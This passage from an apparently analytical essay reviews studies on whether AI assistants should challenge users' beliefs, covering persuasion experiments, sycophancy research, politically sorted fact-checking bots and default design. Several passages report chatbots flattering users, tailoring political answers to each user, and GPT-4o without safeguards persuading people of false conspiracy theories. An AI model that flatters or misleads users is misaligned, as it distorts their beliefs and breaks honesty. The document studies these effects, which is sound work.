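The kind of argument also matters. Suppose someone believes the Moon landings were faked because the flag seems to wave where there is no wind. In one of the conversations for *Just the Facts*, the model's reply was that a horizontal rod held the flag out. This removes the person's reason for the belief, even if the model was set up to change their mind. But a coffee drinker should give less weight to three studies that found harm from coffee if the model citing them was told to argue against coffee, because it would find such studies whether or not coffee is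 harmful. Participants who knew that the AI's purpose was to persuade them were not detectably harder to persuade, which suggests that people may not make this adjustment.

The experiments on promoting conspiracies allow a rough estimate of what a devil's advocate would do to accuracy if it opposed everyone. Let r be the share of users who are right. Let F be the number of points by which it moves people who are wrong, and T the number by which it moves people who are right. The average movement towards the truth is:

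(1 − r) × F − r × T

The figures for the standard GPT-4o can stand in for F (12.9 points, for arguing against mostly false theories) and T (11.9 points, for arguing in favour of them). If 70% of users are right, the result is 0.3 × 12.9 − 0.7 × 11.9, or −4.5 points, so the devil's advocate would leave people further from the truth on average. With the instruction to be accurate, the figures are 11.0 and 4.6, and at the same 70% the gains and losses almost cancel out. That version would help on balance only where users are wrong more than about 30% of the time.

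This calculation is inferred from people who felt unsure about conspiracy theories, and people may respond differently when the subject is an ordinary opinion. Still, it is a reason for an assistant to argue only when the evidence is against the user, not whenever the user has an opinion. GPT-5.2 behaved more like this when it refused to promote false theories.

People can also change their minds twice in one sitting. After GPT-4o without safeguards had persuaded participants of a theory, they were told in a second conversation that it had misled them, and its false claims were rebutted. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. Such a quick reversal of the damage is reassuring, but it also means that a large change straight after a conversation may partly reflect the most recent argument. The two-month follow-up of the original experiment is better evidence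 of a settled change, though it can't show that the new belief is true.

### Paid participants and people who search by choice

Almost everyone in these trials had agreed to take part in a paid study, and *Just the Facts* did not tell participants in advance that it would be about conspiracy theories. This avoids one kind of selective exposure, because people who dislike being challenged did not know to stay away. But it also means the results describe people who sat through a challenge they hadn't asked for. Most people in the experiment by Frimer and colleagues declined to hear from their opponents when given the choice.

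In the second study for *Just the Facts*, 5.1% of participants in the full conversation dropped out after it had begun, compared with 0.8% of those who got a single message. Counting everyone who left as having kept their views barely altered the results. In the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, which used a panel of less committed survey-takers, 43% dropped out when the speaker was an AI and 48% when it was an expert. People leave long surveys for many reasons, so these rates don't measure dislike of the argument, but they suggest that drop-out depends partly on the kind of people a study recruits.

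For people who search by choice, the average effect is roughly the effect on those who stay multiplied by the share who stay. If a conversation lowers a false belief by 12 points but half of the users close the window first, the average is 6. Those who leave early could still learn something, since a single message produced most of the effect of a full conversation. But the people most in need of correction might leave first, which would reduce the average further.

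People who choose to use an assistant may also differ in how easily they change their minds. In the experiments on promoting conspiracies, people who trusted AI shifted more in whichever direction the model argued, while frequent AI users shifted less. Someone who regularly asks an assistant about his health may also trust it, so his response is hard to predict.

The coffee drinker also tells the assistant less than participants in these trials did, since they had to write down what they believed and why before the model said anything. He types a question about the benefits of caffeine and doesn't mention his grandfather. An arguing assistant would have to ask for his reasons, which he may not want to explain, or guess them from earlier chats, which could lead it to rebut an argument he never made. *Just the Facts* suggests that an assistant can at least be open about its aim without losing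 most of its effect. Participants who knew that the AI wanted to change their minds still moved by 9 points, but unlike the coffee drinker, they had a reason to finish the conversation.

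## Whether people keep using an assistant that challenges them

In the trials of assistants that coach or argue, the researchers chose the assistant and mostly paid people to use it. At home, people choose their own, and they can close it, switch to another or tell it to stop challenging them. If the coffee drinker's assistant keeps bringing up his blood pressure, he can ask it to list only coffee's benefits. Every model in *Advising or Convincing?* supplied one-sided arguments on request.

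Selective exposure can therefore apply to the assistant itself. When people choose an assistant that tends to agree with them, that choice can affect every answer they get afterwards, rather than just what they learn from one article.

### How people rate an assistant that agrees

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to validate the person's view, told it to question the view, or gave it no instruction. A control group talked with it about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

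People consistently preferred a chatbot that agreed with them to one that challenged them, and chose to interact with the agreeing one. They thought the agreeing chatbot was unbiased and the challenging one highly biased. The agreeing chatbot also made their views more extreme and more certain, while the challenging one made them less so.

The third experiment, with GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts supporting one side, and others only agreed or disagreed with the user. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on attitudes, and validation for most of the effect on enjoyment. An assistant might therefore keep its users by being warm while still giving them unwelcome facts. This is an inference, because no chatbot in these experiments did both.

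Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found a similar preference when people asked for advice about quarrels. In their most realistic experiment, 800 people described a real conflict of their own and exchanged eight rounds of messages with an AI that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. People who got the endorsing version were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the AI more and rated their likelihood of using it again about 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale, a 13% increase. The researchers did not check whether people actually used it again.

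In both sets of experiments, people mistook agreement for fairness. Cheng and colleagues' participants often called the endorsing AI "objective", "fair" or "honest", and Sharma, Liao and Xiao's participants did not reliably notice when an assistant was biased in their favour. This makes it harder to persuade people to keep using a challenging assistant by appealing to accuracy. Those who leave may believe that the assistant is biased and that they are leaving because they care about the truth.

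Recognising that an assistant flatters them may not make people stop using it either. Tech Times UK's *Voters Are Turning to ChatGPT for Election Advice* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter who spent hours discussing his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. Johnson called it "kind of a people pleaser" that speaks positively about whatever the user leans towards, but used it anyway.

### How much agreement people want

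These experiments compared assistants that agreed with people to assistants that opposed them, which leaves out most of the range in between. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, partly because people often took a neutral reply as approval. Unsurprisingly, people preferred an assistant that took their side to one that told them off, but this doesn't mean they want as much agreement as possible.

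Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether people want more agreement than they already get. They asked 1,510 Americans to make decisions such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger and how to estimate a tax bill. People said which way they were leaning, then made some of the decisions after talking with a standard or more sycophantic version of GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The standard version was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version.

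After each chat, people said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation. The researchers carried out one of these choices for a random 1% of participants, so the question had a small real consequence. About 65% of the answers favoured the same chatbot. Extra sycophancy lowered that share by 1.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8, so the 95% confidence interval is:

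−1.5 ± 1.96 × 0.8 = −3.1 to +0.1 points

The loss could be due to chance, but the interval includes at most a very small gain. People also found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. The newer model, GPT-5.2, raised the share who wanted the same chatbot by about 5 percentage points, so model quality mattered more than the extra agreement.

The results are compatible if people dislike being opposed but don't need more agreement than a standard assistant provides. The subject may also matter, because people have less reason to feel defensive about a tax estimate than about a quarrel or abortion. Conlon and Schwardmann say that politics and personal conflict could turn out differently. Neither team compared a standard assistant with one that adds a little more opposing evidence, a comparison a company would need before broadening its assistant's answers.

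Agreeing with users also did less harm in their experiment than most experts expected. Talking to the standard chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, compared with no chat. That benefit almost disappeared with the more sycophantic version. An assistant people like can therefore still correct them to some extent, at least in decisions like these.

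Companies have little reason of their own to make assistants agree with users less. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, and every model raised more points for the user's leaning than against it. They found no upward trend since 2024, which is evidence against the fear that competition is making models more flattering, but it doesn't suggest that competition will make them less so. Cheng and colleagues argue that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

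### Choosing an assistant by its politics

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, let 293 participants choose between two assistants built for different political audiences. Both ran on GPT-5.1 and checked news headlines. One searched left-leaning outlets and took a liberal point of view, while the other searched right-leaning outlets and took a conservative one. The menu named typical sources for each, such as The Guardian and Mother Jones for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, but did not describe either assistant's politics. Participants used their chosen assistant for all eight headlines.

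| Participants | Chose the left-leaning bot | Chose the right-leaning bot |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 88.8% | 11.2% |
| Moderates | 75.4% | 24.6% |
| Conservatives | 35.8% | 64.2% |

Political agreement explains only part of this, because most moderates and over a third of conservatives chose the left-leaning bot. The calculation that separated agreement from other preferences in White and Horvitz's data also works here. The log odds of choosing the left-leaning bot were 2.07 among liberals and −0.58 among conservatives. Half the difference is 1.33, so agreement multiplied the odds of choosing a bot by about 3.8. Half the sum is 0.74, so a general preference for the left-leaning bot multiplied the odds of choosing it by about 2.1.

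The figure for agreement is twice the 1.92 that Hart and colleagues found for articles, possibly because a name like Breitbart shows which side a source takes more clearly than an article's title does. This is a rough comparison between very different experiments, but it suggests selective exposure could be at least as strong for assistants as for articles. The general preference may reflect which outlets people considered reliable.

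People still learned from a bot they might not have chosen. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues had 412 people use both bots. When a bot correctly called a headline true, trust in the headline rose by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale, and when it correctly called one false, trust fell by 0.78. The bot's politics made little difference, except when a true headline was politically distant from the person reading it. Trust in those headlines rose less if the bot seemed politically distant too.

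Both bots also had to consult fact-checking sites where possible, so they differed less than their politics suggest. Each was right about most headlines, although the right-leaning one was somewhat less accurate. Choosing a like-minded assistant does less harm when every assistant on offer has to get the facts right, because people believed the bots even when the bots were wrong. Trust in a true headline fell by about a point when a bot called it false.

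Some political sorting already happens on the social network X, where users can ask AI accounts to check a post. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand analysed about 1.67 million such requests from February to September 2025. Those who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. In a survey experiment with 1,592 people, when participants knew which model a fact-check came from, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to Grok's fact-checks but not to Perplexity's.

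But an assistant's reputation can be a poor guide to its answers. Grok and Perplexity both rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often. According to the essay *AI's Political Architecture*, Americans who judged how the main models of summer 2025 handled contentious questions rated Grok the most left-wing. A Republican who chose Grok for its reputation could easily have got an unwelcome answer. People who choose an assistant by reputation may therefore see more opposing information than they intended, at least until they notice and switch.

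People might also not need to switch assistants, because one assistant can give different answers to different users. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) sent six assistants the same questions from scripted users who differed only in their stated politics. GPT consistently accommodated the user. Grok accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers, while Claude refused to take a position for most users. A liberal and a conservative who both use ChatGPT could therefore each get answers that suit their politics without having chosen it for that reason.

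Most Americans who use chatbots use ChatGPT. EMI Research Solutions' *From "I've Heard of That" to "I Use It"* found that 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats in a consumer survey had recently used it. Only 8% of adults ever use Grok, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). For now, how an assistant adapts to its user probably matters more than which assistant people pick.

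People also seem to value neutrality. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats thought AI models leaned left, and more people trusted the models when a prompt made them more neutral. But giving a neutral answer is different from challenging something the user has just said. The coffee drinker might trust an assistant that gave him a balanced summary of the coffee studies, but stop trusting it if it argued with him about his grandfather.

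### The "Search Broadly" button

People who value broad answers might ask for them. In Leung and Urminsky's survey of 101 people, 84% were interested in a "Search Broadly" button that would widen their results (95% interval about 77% to 91%). The small sample is less of a problem than the fact that participants only had to say they were interested. They did not have to press the button, read the extra results or give up anything else, and few people like to describe themselves as wanting a narrow search.

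People would also have to remember to use the button when their search was one-sided, and someone who thinks "caffeine health benefits" is a good search has no reason to press it. Leung and Urminsky's other experiments suggest that people often don't notice when a search is one-sided, since a second search did not help them correct the slant of the first.

People's behavior in other settings is less encouraging than what they say about the button. They clicked on a source in an AI overview on only about 1% of visits, and most of Frimer and colleagues' participants turned down a chance to win money for hearing from their political opponents. Both findings involve real choices that require a little effort or discomfort, though neither tests the button directly. A better test would add the button to a working assistant for a few weeks and record who pressed it and on which topics.

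The survey also does not show who the other 16% were. If they held the firmest views, the button would not help the people who needed it most.

### A strong tool and a weak default

A tool's average benefit depends on who turns it on, just as the effect of an arguing assistant depends on who stays:

average benefit = share who use it × average benefit among users

Trials usually estimate how much the assistant helps by assigning it to everyone. That estimate is too high for everyday use if the people who would benefit most are also the least likely to choose an assistant that challenges them.

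Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 people in 100 are mildly biased and 20 are strongly biased. One tool argues with its users, but people have to turn it on. It brings a mildly biased person's beliefs 5 points closer to the evidence and a strongly biased person's 20 points closer. A second tool adds a short passage presenting the opposing view to every answer unless people turn it off, and has only a quarter of the first tool's effect.

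| | Strong tool, off unless chosen | Weak tool, on by default |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to a mildly biased user | 5 points | 1.25 points |
| Benefit to a strongly biased user | 20 points | 5 points |
| Mildly biased people who use it | 30% | 95% |
| Strongly biased people who use it | 5% | 60% |
| Average benefit in a trial that assigns it to everyone | 8 points | 2 points |
| Average benefit in real life | 1.4 points | 1.55 points |

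In a trial, the strong tool looks four times as good as the weak default. In real life, only 25% of people use it (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5%), so a researcher might expect an average benefit of 25% × 8, or 2 points. The actual average is 1.4 because nearly all the users are mildly biased and have less to gain. The weak default does slightly better overall, and strongly biased people gain an average of 3 points from it, compared with 1 from the strong tool.

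A small change in the assumptions reverses the result. If about 9% of strongly biased people chose the strong tool instead of 5%, the two tools would tie. If a third of both groups chose it, roughly the share who accepted Frimer's offer, its average benefit would be 2.7 points, well above the other tool's. So the example doesn't prove that defaults are better. To compare the tools, researchers need to know how many people with weak views and how many with strong views use each one, and no trial of a search assistant has measured this.

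The share of users can also fall over time. If an assistant lost 5% of its remaining users every month because it annoyed them, it would have 0.95¹², or 54%, left after a year. A one-session trial can't detect this loss, even though it would nearly halve the tool's benefit.

### Defaults and consent

Leung and Urminsky argue that search tools already default to returning whatever best matches the query, which gives narrow results to anyone who types a narrow query. People tend to stay with defaults, so this one has a large effect, even though nobody chose it to protect people's beliefs. The researchers think companies should question the default. Their participants rated broader results about as useful and relevant as narrow ones.

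However, the participants did not know that the researchers had broadened their results. This is acceptable in an experiment if the researchers explain it afterwards, but a company that did the same would be changing what people believe without telling them. The coffee drinker may have asked only about benefits because his doctor has already told him the risks. If so, an assistant that adds the risks would be mistaking a specific question for a biased one.

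An assistant has to leave something out of every answer, so no default is completely neutral, but some defaults are easier to justify than others. A company whose assistant answers the question as asked can at least cite the user's own words as its reason. If the assistant adds something else, the company needs further justification, such as evidence that people who ask narrow questions usually want a fuller answer.

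Few of Leung and Urminsky's participants said they had been trying to confirm a belief. The others may have wanted a broader answer than the one they asked for. This argument is stronger for health questions than for politics, where more people may know which side they want to hear.

Rieger and colleagues' objection to hiding results is weaker when an assistant's default is to add information rather than remove it. If the coffee drinker gets the benefits he asked for, followed by two sentences on blood pressure, he loses a few seconds but no information. The remaining problem is that somebody has to decide which questions have another side and what that side is. A company could broaden the answers of one party's supporters more than the other's, and users would not notice because each sees only their own answers. Outside audits with scripted users, like the one that found Grok treating conservatives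 and liberals differently, could detect this.

The most direct answer to the objection about consent is to tell people about the default and let them turn it off. An assistant could say that it has added the main risks and offer to leave them out next time. Telling people might not make the answer much less effective, since people in *Just the Facts* still changed their minds when they knew that the AI was trying to persuade them. But it might drive some users away. People became less willing to let an AI challenge them again when DiGiuseppe and Robison warned them about an AI's political bias.

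Letting people turn off the challenges also brings back selective exposure, because the people with the strongest views are probably the most likely to do it. A company could reduce this effect by making the off switch apply to only one topic or conversation. A man who was tired of being challenged about blood pressure would then still get both sides when he asked about a vaccine, although an assistant that respects his choice would have to let him turn the challenges off there too.
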